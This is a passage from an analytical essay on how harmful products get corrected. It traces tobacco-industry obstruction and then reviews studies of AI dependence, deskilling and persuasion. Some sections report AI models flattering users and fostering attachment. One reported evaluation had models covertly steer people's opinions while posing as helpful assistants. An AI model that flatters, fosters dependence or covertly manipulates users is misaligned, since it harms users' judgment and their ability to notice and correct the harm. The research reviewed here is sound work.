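The campaign against the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) targeted the fourth step, official action. The agency was preparing an assessment of the risks of second-hand smoke, with a technical compendium that included the figure of 37,000 heart deaths. In June 1990 Thomas Bliley, a congressman from Virginia and an ally of the industry, wrote to the head of the EPA to denounce Glantz's estimate as outlandish. He later helped carry out the "sand in the gears" tactics that Philip Morris had designed. According to Landman and Glantz, the tactics delayed the assessment by two and a half years, until December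 1992, and the EPA never published the compendium.

Philip Morris also made plans to discourage such research. Its "Action Plan: Scientists" proposed advertisements that would embarrass researchers in front of their peers, letters to their deans, and a warning from friendly politicians that "funding sloppy tobacco research is no longer 'cost-free'". It singled out Glantz, who had won a grant of nearly $600,000 from the National Cancer Institute for work that included tracking the industry's campaign contributions. In March 1995 the *Washington Times* published an advertisement attacking the grant. The organizer of the club that placed it ran a smokers' rights group that Philip Morris supported. Hill had advised against personal attacks forty years earlier, but the company now made them through third parties so that its name would not appear.

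Glantz was both the target of this campaign and a co-author of the article about it, so he had a personal interest in the article's conclusions. But the article draws on some 500 documents from an archive that other researchers can search, and the payments and plans they record do not depend on his interpretation. The figure of two and a half years, however, depends on a judgment about when the EPA would have finished without the industry's interference.

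### Nicotine and light cigarettes

The final step of correction is that users can stop using the product. Tobacco companies benefited here from their customers' dependence, in the form of nicotine addiction. Smokers who believed all the medical evidence could still find it very hard to quit.

According to the D.C. Circuit's summary, the companies researched how nicotine acts on the body and how a cigarette's design affects the dose. They recognized internally that smoking was addictive and engineered their products to create and sustain the addiction, while publicly denying for decades that they did so or that smoking was addictive. These false denials helped make people dependent, because people who don't know that a product is addictive underestimate how hard it will be to quit and may start using it assuming they can stop whenever they like.

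Tobacco companies aimed light and low-tar cigarettes at smokers who were worried about their health or thinking of quitting. These cigarettes yield less tar and nicotine in official tests, but addicted smokers compensate by puffing more often, inhaling more deeply, smoking more cigarettes or covering the ventilation holes with their fingers, so their intake of both rises again. The companies knew by the late 1960s and early 1970s that these brands were unlikely to make smoking healthier. For a time they understood compensation better than public health officials did, and they kept promoting the brands as "health reassurance".

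This tactic let the industry benefit from successful correction. Smokers had believed the warnings about harm and decided to act on them, and the companies sold them a way to act that kept them smoking.

### Voluntary agreements and courtroom victories

Companies facing regulation can sometimes prevent it by agreeing to a weaker, voluntary version. The British government's first voluntary agreement with the tobacco industry, in 1972, provided for "health hints" on cigarette packs, such as leaving a long stub. Gilmore and colleagues cite a 1989 strategy document showing that tobacco companies knew such agreements didn't work. The companies promoted them to keep out mandatory rules and gain credibility with governments, then quietly got around them. Such an agreement obstructs official action because the government appears to have acted already. It also leaves nothing to enforce, since breaking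 a voluntary promise is not an offense.

Britain did not make health warnings on cigarette packs compulsory until 1991, and they covered only 6% of each pack. A European directive that Margaret Thatcher's government had opposed prompted the change.

The tobacco industry won in American courts for about forty years. According to *History of Tobacco Product Litigation*, an appendix to a report from the US Department of Health and Human Services, suits over the health effects of cigarettes began in the mid-1950s but did not deeply affect tobacco control until the mid-1990s. The companies deliberately made each case so expensive that few smokers could afford to bring one. Most attempts to combine claims also failed. In 1996 an appeals court refused to let a coalition of more than 50 law firms represent all of the country's addicted smokers in a single suit. The firms then filed similar suits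 in nearly half the states, but only one reached trial.

Doubt also helped the companies in court. As long as they denied that smoking caused disease, plaintiffs had to prove it again in every case, and the best evidence of what the companies knew was in their own files. Kessler saw evidence that the companies had destroyed relevant documents and that their employees and attorneys had concealed research. This conduct continued after the government sued in 1999. According to the Department of Justice, the court imposed a $2.75 million sanction in that case because Philip Morris executives had broken an order to preserve documents.

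By 1990, plaintiffs suing tobacco companies had been losing for more than three decades. An observer that year could have made the same mistake about the courts as the observer of phenobarbital in 1980, and assumed that a long delay was permanent.

### Why correction came anyway

The industry never controlled the basic evidence. An epidemiologist could get the patients and death certificates needed to compare the death rates of smokers and nonsmokers without asking a tobacco company. Independent researchers could repeat the work even if the industry disputed the statistics and paid for other studies. In the GPT-4o episode, by contrast, only OpenAI could examine the training signals that had caused the fault. In 1964 the US Surgeon General, the government's chief spokesman on public health, published a report concluding that smoking causes lung cancer in men. The report attracted enormous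 press coverage, and in 1965 Congress passed a law requiring a warning on cigarette packs.

Smoking then declined for decades while the companies were still denying the harm. The CDC's National Health Interview Survey found that about 42% of American adults smoked in 1965, 24% in 1998 and 12% in 2022, so more than half of the fall came before the major legal settlement of 1998. Many millions of people had already believed the science and quit by the 1990s, although accounts that focus on leaked memos and trials can make it seem that the public was deceived until then.

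The industry's legal position collapsed over a much shorter period, in large part because of the documents. In 1994 an anonymous sender mailed thousands of pages of Brown & Williamson's internal papers to Glantz, and researchers published the first analysis of such documents in 1995. State attorneys general were meanwhile suing to recover what their states had spent treating sick smokers. States could afford long cases, so the industry's strategy of exhausting plaintiffs worked badly against them. The states had also never chosen to smoke, which weakened the argument that smokers were responsible for their own illnesses. They could also use discovery to demand more documents.

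Liggett, a small manufacturer, also broke with the other companies. It admitted that smoking causes cancer and is addictive, and it cooperated with the attorneys general against them. The companies had designed Operation Berkshire and the earlier agreements to prevent this kind of defection.

Political action was less successful at first. In June 1997 the attorneys general and the companies agreed on a broad settlement, which needed legislation to take effect. The bill would have given the Food and Drug Administration wide powers over tobacco, set aside $2.5 billion a year for prevention, and fined the companies up to $2 billion a year if youth smoking did not fall fast enough. Congress failed to pass it in 1998. The attorneys general of 46 states and the District of Columbia then negotiated a narrower agreement with the companies, the Master Settlement Agreement; the other four states had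 settled separately. It gave the states money, restricted marketing and required the release of some industry documents. It also dissolved the Council for Tobacco Research, the Tobacco Institute and the Center for Indoor Air Research, as *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* notes.

So when Congress was blocked, the courts provided a partial substitute. Observers cited by HHS were most disappointed that the states did not keep funding tobacco control programs with the settlement money. Congress eventually drew on language from the failed bill to pass a 2009 law that gave the Food and Drug Administration authority over tobacco.

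Individual smokers began to win more often too. In a Florida case, *Engle*, a jury found in 1999 that cigarettes were addictive and caused 20 diseases and that the companies had conspired to conceal the risks. The state's supreme court later threw out a $145 billion award and broke up the group claim, but it let former members rely on many of the jury's findings in their own suits. They no longer had to prove that smoking causes the diseases in question, so the companies could not reopen that question in every trial. By the end of 2013, plaintiffs had won 71 of the 105 verdicts in these follow-up cases. (Documents obtained through discovery have since played a part in trials over social media.)

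The federal case before Kessler shows how slow enforcement can be after a clear ruling. In 2005, during the trial, the appeals court ruled that the racketeering law did not allow her to make the companies surrender past profits. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*, political appointees at the Justice Department then ordered the government's lawyers to cut their demands to $14.5 billion, including $10 billion for a program to help people stop smoking. Kessler concluded that she could not order such a program because the law allowed only measures to prevent future fraud. She banned descriptions such as "light" and "low tar" and ordered the companies to publish corrective statements about the harms of smoking and their own manipulation of cigarettes.

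Those statements appeared in newspapers and on television in 2017 and 2018, after years of appeals, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids gives later deadlines of June 2018 for company websites, November 2018 for cigarette packs, and 2023 for shops. The companies began to correct the record in newspapers 11 years after the judge's order and 63 years after the Frank Statement, when most of the smokers who had read it were presumably dead.

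### The same tactics in other industries

These methods are relevant to other products because they did not depend on anything peculiar to cigarettes. In *The science of spin*, Goldberg and Vandenberg (2021) compared five cases: the tobacco industry, the coal industry, the sugar industry, the maker of the weedkiller atrazine, and a group of scientists around the Marshall Institute, a think tank that played down global warming. They read books, journal articles, journalism and legal evidence on each case, listed the ways the organizations had tried or planned to mislead people, and recorded which organizations used each one.

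The paper identified 28 tactics. All five organizations used five of them: exaggerating flaws in the design of unwelcome studies, recruiting reputable supporters, misrepresenting data, using exaggerated or absolutist language, and gaining influence over government. Another six tactics appeared in four cases, six in three, eight in two, and three in only one. Only the tobacco industry altered its product to make it seem healthier.

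The study is good evidence that the methods spread from one industry to another, but not that they work. Goldberg and Vandenberg describe the five shared tactics as the most effective, yet they counted how many organizations used each tactic and did not measure the results. They also selected cases that were already well documented and known to be destructive, did not conduct a systematic review, and sometimes had to infer intent.

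The list also has no comparison group of honest disputes, which makes it harder to use for identifying manufactured doubt in another industry. Scientists with no financial interest routinely criticize one another's study designs, and an innocent company would also recruit reputable experts to defend it. Technology firms' funding of academic research is therefore, by itself, weak evidence of a tobacco-style campaign. The best evidence against the tobacco companies was that they privately accepted the claims they disputed in public.

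### How much of the delay was the campaign's doing

The documents show what the companies intended and did. The court's findings strengthen this evidence because the companies had a full opportunity to challenge it and an appeals court reviewed the decision.

Neither the documents nor the court findings can establish how many years of delay the campaign caused. The industry can't be blamed for all 59 years between the research of 1950 and the federal law of 2009, because correction takes time even when nobody manufactures doubt. Among the withdrawn medicines described earlier, the median wait was six years, and few medicines are as popular as cigarettes were in 1950, when smoking was an ordinary part of social life and whole regions made their living from tobacco. Addiction would have kept many people smoking even if the companies had confessed in 1954.

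The courts did not have to answer this question either. The D.C. Circuit explained that the fraud laws punish a scheme to defraud whether or not it succeeds. The government must prove that a false statement concerned something that would matter to a reasonable person, but not that anyone acted on it. Kessler could therefore find that the companies had defrauded smokers for decades without finding that the fraud kept anyone smoking longer.

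It is difficult to estimate the delay by comparing countries where the industry ran its campaign with similar countries where it didn't, because the largest companies had agreed on a common position across borders in Operation Berkshire. The delay to the EPA assessment is easier to judge because only one agency was involved and it had a single document to finish, and Landman and Glantz's estimate of two and a half years is plausible. Adding up the delays from such episodes would not give a total for the whole campaign, because some episodes overlapped and others may have made no difference.

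Even without a total, tobacco can be judged by the three tests for disabling. It passes the first because cigarette sales paid for the campaign, so the harmful product helped cause the loss of correction capacity. It fails the second because the loss was never large enough to stop correction altogether, and the third because several channels stayed open, including independent science, the state governments and, in Britain's case, European law.

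### Harms that nobody corrected

One could object that tobacco was bound to look like a case of delayed correction, because corrected harms are a selected sample. Researchers can read the companies' memos largely because the companies lost in court. If an industry had succeeded completely, its files would still be closed and the public might not suspect that its product was harmful. Jedlička's warning about survivorship bias applies here, and the reviews of withdrawn medicines have the same problem.

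The objection is right that the tobacco case doesn't show that most harms get corrected, or that the next one will be. But however it was selected, the case is a counterexample to the stronger claim that a rich industry with an addictive product and decades of determined obstruction is enough to disable correction.

The sample can also include harms that people have noticed but only partly corrected. Gilmore and colleagues point to alcohol, ultra-processed food and gambling, where the British government still works in partnership with the companies even though researchers have documented the harms. Tobacco may belong in this group to some extent, since they think that progress in Britain has stalled and that companies are using e-cigarettes to regain a role in policymaking. Comparing these cases with more successful ones could show which conditions, such as a legal ban on the industry's involvement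 in policy, allow society to correct a harm fully. The World Health Organization's tobacco treaty contains a rule of this kind, Article 5.3, which grew out of what the internal documents revealed.

Somebody noticed each of these harms. A harm that prevented its own discovery would be missing from any historical sample. To find such a harm, researchers would have to examine people who use a product and have no complaint about it.

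## Experiments and usage data on dependence on AI

Experiments on dependence include users who have no complaint, since most participants like the product well enough. Dependence on AI can take three forms, which could affect correction differently. Someone who is emotionally attached to a chatbot may not want anyone to correct it. Someone who has let a skill lapse may find it hard to stop using the product or to tell when it is wrong. An institution that has reorganized its work around AI may oppose restrictions because it could not operate under them. Researchers can study attachment and skill fairly directly by giving people an AI system and then taking it away, but there is less evidence on institutions.

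### Emotional attachment

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), a team from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, ran a four-week randomized trial of ordinary chatbot use, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice with personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, compulsive use, and emotional dependence, meaning distress at being separated from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it.

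The differences between the groups were small. With time spent held constant, the neutral voice lowered emotional dependence by an estimated 0.07 points on a five-point scale compared with text, and the engaging voice lowered it by 0.11. Personal topics lowered dependence by 0.06 compared with a free choice of topic, but raised loneliness by 0.03 points on a four-point scale. The engaging voice and personal topics, which seem most likely to make people dependent, therefore did not produce the most dependence.

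People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended the month more dependent, lonelier and less sociable. But participants chose how long to talk, and lonely people may have talked more. Everyone in the trial also used a chatbot, so it can't show whether a month of ChatGPT makes people more dependent than a month without it. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely above the required minimum, which suggests that few felt compelled to continue.

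Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, report a further result from the same 981 people, so this is not a replication. At the start and end of the month, participants said whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. Among those assigned personal topics, preference for a human fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Both figures hardly changed among those assigned impersonal topics. Because topics were assigned at random, this is fairly good evidence that confiding in a chatbot makes people more inclined to do it again, although it is based on their stated preferences, not on whom they later turned to.

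Together, the two papers report that personal conversations with a chatbot made people slightly less distressed at the thought of losing it but more likely to choose it over a friend. This shift is milder than addiction, but it could still affect the first step of correction, because a person who confides mainly in a chatbot has fewer friends who could notice that its advice is going wrong.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring what addiction researchers mean by dependence, in which people keep wanting something even as they like it less. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked every weekday to a version of Llama-3.1-70B, an AI model that anyone can download and modify. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activations to make some versions cold and formal and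 others "relationship-seeking", meaning that they joked, claimed to have feelings and acted like a friend.

In the first conversation, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. Averaged over the month, sadness when conversations ended was 6 points higher with the warm versions, and it grew. Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of all participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less. They estimate that one extra person developed this pattern for every 23 people who got a warm version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if the conversations were also about emotional subjects. The warm versions did not detectably improve emotional or social health.

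This is the best evidence that a design choice can cause something like dependence, but it doesn't show that people can't stop. The measure of "wanting" was sadness, which rose mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, and people can be sad about losing something they can easily give up.

In a smaller trial, 183 people spent at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either with a companion chatbot or playing word games. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) reports no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot, according to a summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). A trial this small could easily miss an effect on one person in 23. Its comparison group is still useful, because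 some apparent attachment to AI may be the ordinary habit of doing something pleasant every day.

Sycophancy could strengthen attachment to AI by making a faulty product more attractive. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read an AI's verdict on it. In the other, they discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI over eight exchanges. In both, people who got the sycophantic AI rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. They also rated its answers 9% higher, even though it made them 28% less willing to apologize or make amends in the imagined dispute and 10% less willing in the real one.

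If that holds outside the laboratory, users will tend to return to the product that is harming their judgment, and their ratings will favor it, as with the GPT-4o update. But the participants only stated an intention, after a single session. Cheng and colleagues also instructed the non-sycophantic AI in the live experiment to treat the user's behavior as unjustified and morally unacceptable. Some of the 13% may therefore reflect a dislike of being condemned, and a neutral AI might have done nearly as well as the flattering one.

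### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

On 6 and 7 August 2025, OpenAI made a new model, GPT-5, the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Users began protesting within hours under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought the old model back as an option. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analyzed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and about 13% described relying on it for work. One user called the sudden loss "a huge blow to business".

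These posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are weak evidence of how many of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users felt the same. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) covers a much larger collection of roughly 57,000 posts that could be sorted by theme. Of these, 15% were about people's experiences with GPT-4o and 11% were about the campaign's collective action.

Attachment clearly didn't make these users passive. They organized, many argued that they had a right to choose, and a large company gave way in less than two weeks. Attachment did affect the aim of their campaign, which was to keep a product in use. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) mentions one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal, which would make the attachment a safety problem in itself. If a regulator had ordered the removal, the same people might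 have lobbied the regulator. An earlier case is Replika, a companion app that dropped erotic role-play in 2023. Lai cites research in which users experienced that change as the death of their companion.

A less alarming reading is that the protesters had ordinary complaints. Many said that GPT-5 was worse at their work, and paying customers had lost a tool without notice. People also protest when a social network rearranges its pages, which can be explained without addiction. The campaign did not settle whether GPT-4o would remain available. OpenAI later announced that it would end access in February 2026 through its API, which outside software uses to connect to the model.

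### Loss of skill

To find out whether AI weakens a skill, researchers have to test people after they lose access to it. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports such a test in mathematics classes. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial ran for four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023, with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms at a large Turkish high school. Some students practiced with a chatbot much like ChatGPT, some with a version whose instructions were meant to protect learning, and others with no AI. According to an abstract of the working paper, reproduced in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the plain chatbot improved performance during practice by 48% and the protective version by 127%. Once the AI was gone, students who had used the plain chatbot did 17%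 worse than those who had never had it.

Knowledge at Wharton's *Without guardrails, generative AI can harm education* reports that the students who used AI were also too optimistic about how much they had learned. This may be the more important finding for the correction process, because people who believe a product is teaching them have no reason to complain about it. But the trial covered only four sessions at one school, and it measured how well students learned new material. It doesn't show that people lose skills they already have, or that the students failed to catch up later.

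Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a similar effect in American adults after less than 15 minutes. Participants worked through fraction problems, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers removed the AI without warning for the last three problems. In the first experiment, the AI group solved 57% of these and the control group 74%. Part of that gap was an artifact of how the researchers excluded participants. They had dropped anyone who couldn't solve a few of the earlier problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass that check by copying the AI's answers. In a second experiment, they screened everyone beforehand, and the gap shrank to 71% for the AI group against 77% for the control group. The AI group also skipped more problems (10% against 7%), but that difference could have been due to chance.

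How people used the AI seems to matter. In the second experiment, those who mostly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. But participants chose their own approach, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Payment also didn't depend on correct answers, so some participants may have been able to add fractions but resented doing by hand what the AI had just been doing for them.

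Other experiments have had mixed results. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports a randomized experiment on a workplace-style problem. People who had used an AI assistant did no worse on follow-up questions without it, and less-educated participants did modestly better. The questions came immediately afterwards and concerned the same problem, so they tested what people had taken in more than whether they could do such work alone. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute by themselves, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. Those who asked for help may have done so because they were already slower.

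Some hospitals use AI during colonoscopies to highlight possible polyps, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In Poland, Budzyń and colleagues measured how often 19 experienced doctors at four centers found an adenoma, a precancerous kind of polyp, when working without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that the rate fell from 28.4% in the three months before the centers introduced AI to 22.4% in the three months after, across 1,443 procedures. That would mean about 60 fewer patients with a detected adenoma in every 1,000.

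However, the study was not randomized, and the patients examined without AI after the change may have differed from those before it. The doctors also became much busier. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, and tired or hurried doctors might miss more polyps with or without AI.

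A Norwegian trial found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after they used an AI detection system, and measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
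| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors performed better while they had the AI. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found that they then performed about as well without it as they had at the start, so they had neither learned from the system nor lost skill by using it.

The Norwegian result weakens the evidence from the Polish study but doesn't refute it. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after using AI were 0.93 times the odds before, with a margin of error from 0.76 to 1.12. This rules out a drop as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69, but a smaller drop would be consistent with both studies. The two studies counted different kinds of polyp, so the comparison is rough. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without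 it. They may never have relied on it, in which case using it was unlikely to weaken their own ability to find polyps.

### Why people may be unable to leave one at a time

A person can also be stuck with a product they neither love nor need, because everyone else uses it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, call this a product market trap, in which a product's own users would prefer that it didn't exist. They tested for one by asking American college students questions about TikTok and Instagram with real money at stake. The Hamilton Project's *Product market traps in social media* (2026) reports that four weeks of access to TikTok was worth an average of $55 to a student if other people kept using it. But current users would have paid an average of $24 to have TikTok deactivated for those four weeks for everyone on their campus, including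 themselves. The average rose to $43 when it included students who didn't use TikTok.

These answers are consistent, as a small calculation shows if we treat the averages as the values of one typical user. If life on a campus without TikTok is set at $0, using TikTok along with everyone else is worth −$24. The student would need $55 to give it up alone, so being the only one without it is worth −$79. A student who decides alone therefore stays, because −$24 is better than −$79. Every student would be better off if nobody on campus used TikTok, but no student can bring that about by leaving alone.

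Bursztyn and colleagues also asked students why they used a product they wished would disappear, and the most common answer was fear of missing out. Quitting individually is a poor remedy for such a harm because each person who leaves misses out and does almost nothing to free the others. Anyone who judged the product by its usage figures would count all of these students as satisfied customers.

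The trap prevents only the last step of correction, in which users leave. It may even help the political step, since people who would pay to get rid of a product, unlike the GPT-4o campaigners, are likely to support a rule against it.

The experiment was about social media, and how far its results apply to AI depends on how the AI is used. A student who fears that classmates are writing better essays with a chatbot, or a firm whose rivals have cut their costs with one, could be in the same position as a TikTok user. Someone who talks to a companion chatbot probably isn't, because going without one is not much worse when other people use them.

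### What usage figures leave out

AI use for emotional support is already common. Before their trial, Kirk and colleagues surveyed British adults and found that 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, 8% weekly and 4% daily. Shi and colleagues cite an American survey in which about a quarter of AI users had used it for emotional support. Such conversations make up only about 3% of the total, according to reports on ChatGPT and Claude.

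Counts like these show how many people would notice if the product went away, but not how much they would lose. Adoption figures for firms and government agencies have the same problem. Suppose one agency uses AI every day to draft letters that its staff could easily write themselves, and another uses it only to detect fraud but has dismissed the investigators who used to do that work. A survey would record both as users and might rate the first as the heavier user, but only the second would struggle to do its work if a court ordered it to stop using AI.

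The Norwegian trial can be read as a test of what happens when an institution stops using AI, since three clinics used an AI system and then did without it. Their doctors found polyps in 29.7% of procedures before they used the AI and 30.0% after they stopped, so on this measure the clinics were not dependent. If the Polish figures do reflect lost skill, switching off the AI at those four centers would have left patients with less reliable examinations until the doctors recovered. A hospital in that position would have a good reason to oppose a ban even if the product were faulty. The clinics in both countries had kept their doctors, however. Stopping would be harder for an institution that had replaced its staff, because it would have to hire and train new people first.

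Users can often escape a bad AI product by moving to another provider, which is evidence against dependence on any one company. One #Keep4o post about leaving ChatGPT for Google's rival product reads, "Maybe it's time I get used to Gemini". Lai also describes research on the companion app Soulmate, which found that some users tried to recreate their companion on another service when the app shut down. But switching helps only if the new product lacks the harm. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models from several companies and found that on average they endorsed users' actions about 50% more than people did. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer models were more relationship-seeking, by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. A user who changes provider to escape either fault may gain as little as a smoker who switched to light cigarettes.

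### Nicotine and the three tests

AI dependence resembles nicotine addiction in that people can keep wanting the product after they stop liking it, and the seller profits either way. The differences are large, though. Addictive substances typically create stronger dependence at higher doses, whereas Kirk and colleagues found that attachment peaked with moderately warm AI and that the warmest version put people off. Tobacco companies also fostered addiction knowingly, while a chatbot can become ingratiating without anyone planning it. None of these trials found people unable to stop, as many smokers are. AI could still be harder to give up in one respect. A smoker who quits loses little of practical use, but someone who quits AI may lose help with a job, and could need that help more than before if their skills have declined.

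The evidence that the harm itself causes the loss of capacity, the first of the three tests, is moderately strong for individuals. Randomized trials show that a warmer design increases attachment and that having answers on demand can reduce later performance. On the second test, the loss so far is much too small to stop correction. The effects are modest, several studies found none, and even the successful campaign by attached users to keep GPT-4o preserved only that one model, and only temporarily. But the longest of the randomized trials lasted four weeks, which may be too short to detect harms that build up slowly, as those of smoking do.

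The third test is whether any other channel for correction is left. Attached users may defend a product, and trapped users may be unable to leave it, but legislators, judges and people who don't use it can still act. California, for example, passed a law on companion chatbots in October 2025, which Shi and colleagues consider a good start but too narrow, and families have sued chatbot makers. Dependence would threaten correction much more if the people in those other channels came to rely on AI to judge AI itself.

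## Experiments and polls on public belief about AI

A person who wonders whether a chatbot is safe can ask the chatbot. If its answers make it seem safer than it is, AI could weaken the third step of correction, in which the public comes to believe that a product is harmful. This worry is narrower than the common one that AI spreads falsehoods. People could believe many false things about vaccines or elections and still learn that an AI product was hurting them, or they could be well informed about everything except AI.

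A company or government could use AI to persuade people that AI is safe. AI systems could also give answers that favor AI, or the company that made them, without being asked to. Researchers know a good deal about how well AI persuades people in general, but much less about how it affects people's beliefs about AI.

### How well AI persuades people

*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 4,829 Americans in late 2022. Some participants read a short argument by GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, early models from OpenAI, while a control group read a neutral text, such as a history of skiing. On a scale from 0 to 100, the AI arguments raised support for a public smoking ban by 3.6 points and for an assault weapons ban by 1.8. Support for four other policies, including a carbon tax, rose by an average of about 3 points. Arguments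 by ordinary people worked about as well on the first two policies. In the gun control experiment, 94% of those who read an AI argument thought a human had written it.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports experiments in which GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive when British adults talked to it than when they read a single message from it.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the most demanding comparison of AI and human persuasion. Its four experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026 and covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with one of ten positions on British policy before and after talking with a partner who argued for it. The partner was either an AI system or a human, and the researchers did not tell participants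 which. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics.

The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The researchers let the debaters choose the issues, paid them for about eight hours of preparation and offered prizes of up to £1,000. AI still beat them and every other group. The table gives the results in points on a 100-point scale.

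| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement compared with control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Coaching did not close the gap. Forty-three of the debaters came back after two four-hour sessions with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said at any point in their old conversations, and the AI still led by 4.1 points. Its lead disappeared only when the researchers made it match the debaters' message length and writing speed.

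The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can deliver. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when the researchers slowed it down, and across the groups more claims went with more persuasion. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of mind. Participants were also very poor at noticing inaccuracy. Whether they felt that their partner had made things up had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were wrong. This result is more worrying than the AI's victory over the debaters, because correction depends on the public being able to tell a well-supported finding from a poorly supported one.

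When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* had found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. An industry that wanted to keep the public calm about its product would therefore need to repeat the message, as the tobacco companies did. Daily chatbot use could provide that repetition, but nobody has yet tested whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

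Correcting harms also requires people to act on their beliefs. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults in which AI systems encouraged people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Talking to the AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in the first experiment and 19.7 points more likely in the second. But the versions of the AI that changed the most opinions did not win the most signatures. The AI mainly changed the opinions of people who didn't yet support the cause, while the signatures came mainly from people who already did.

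Persuasive AI could help correction as easily as hinder it. A group campaigning for stricter rules on chatbots could use AI to get people who are already worried to sign, write or donate. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) reports that in an experiment with more than 2,300 Americans before the 2024 election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale. As long as both sides can use equally good tools, persuasive AI doesn't obviously favor the industry.

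The two sides might not have equally good tools, however. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that build the best systems can decide which positions those systems will argue for. A tobacco company could refuse to run a health campaign's ads in its own magazine, but it couldn't stop the campaigners from hiring a good copywriter. An AI company could come closer to doing that by having its systems refuse to argue its critics' case, but this would work only if its rivals and the makers of freely downloadable models did the same.

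AI may also be less persuasive outside an experiment. These researchers paid their participants, and the conversations in the first three debating and canvassing experiments lasted a median of 14 minutes. Few people would spend that long with a chatbot used to lobby them.

### Persuasion about AI itself

All of these experiments set out to measure persuasion in general, and none of Bai and colleagues' policies concerned AI. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes a safety evaluation that did include AI as a topic. Testers told AI models to pose as a helpful assistant while steering people toward a chosen opinion on questions such as whether schools should allow ChatGPT in lessons and whether self-driving cars will make roads safer. But AI was only one of several controversial subjects in the evaluation, along with nuclear energy and genetic testing.

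In the most relevant experiment, *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans discussed policy proposals with one of six AI models or, in the control group, chatted with a model about travel. Six of the 12 policy topics concerned chatbots, including how human-like they should be and what sources they should use. The models had no instructions to persuade, but 43.8% of the people who discussed the chatbot topics said afterwards that the conversation had changed their views, about the same share as for ordinary political topics.

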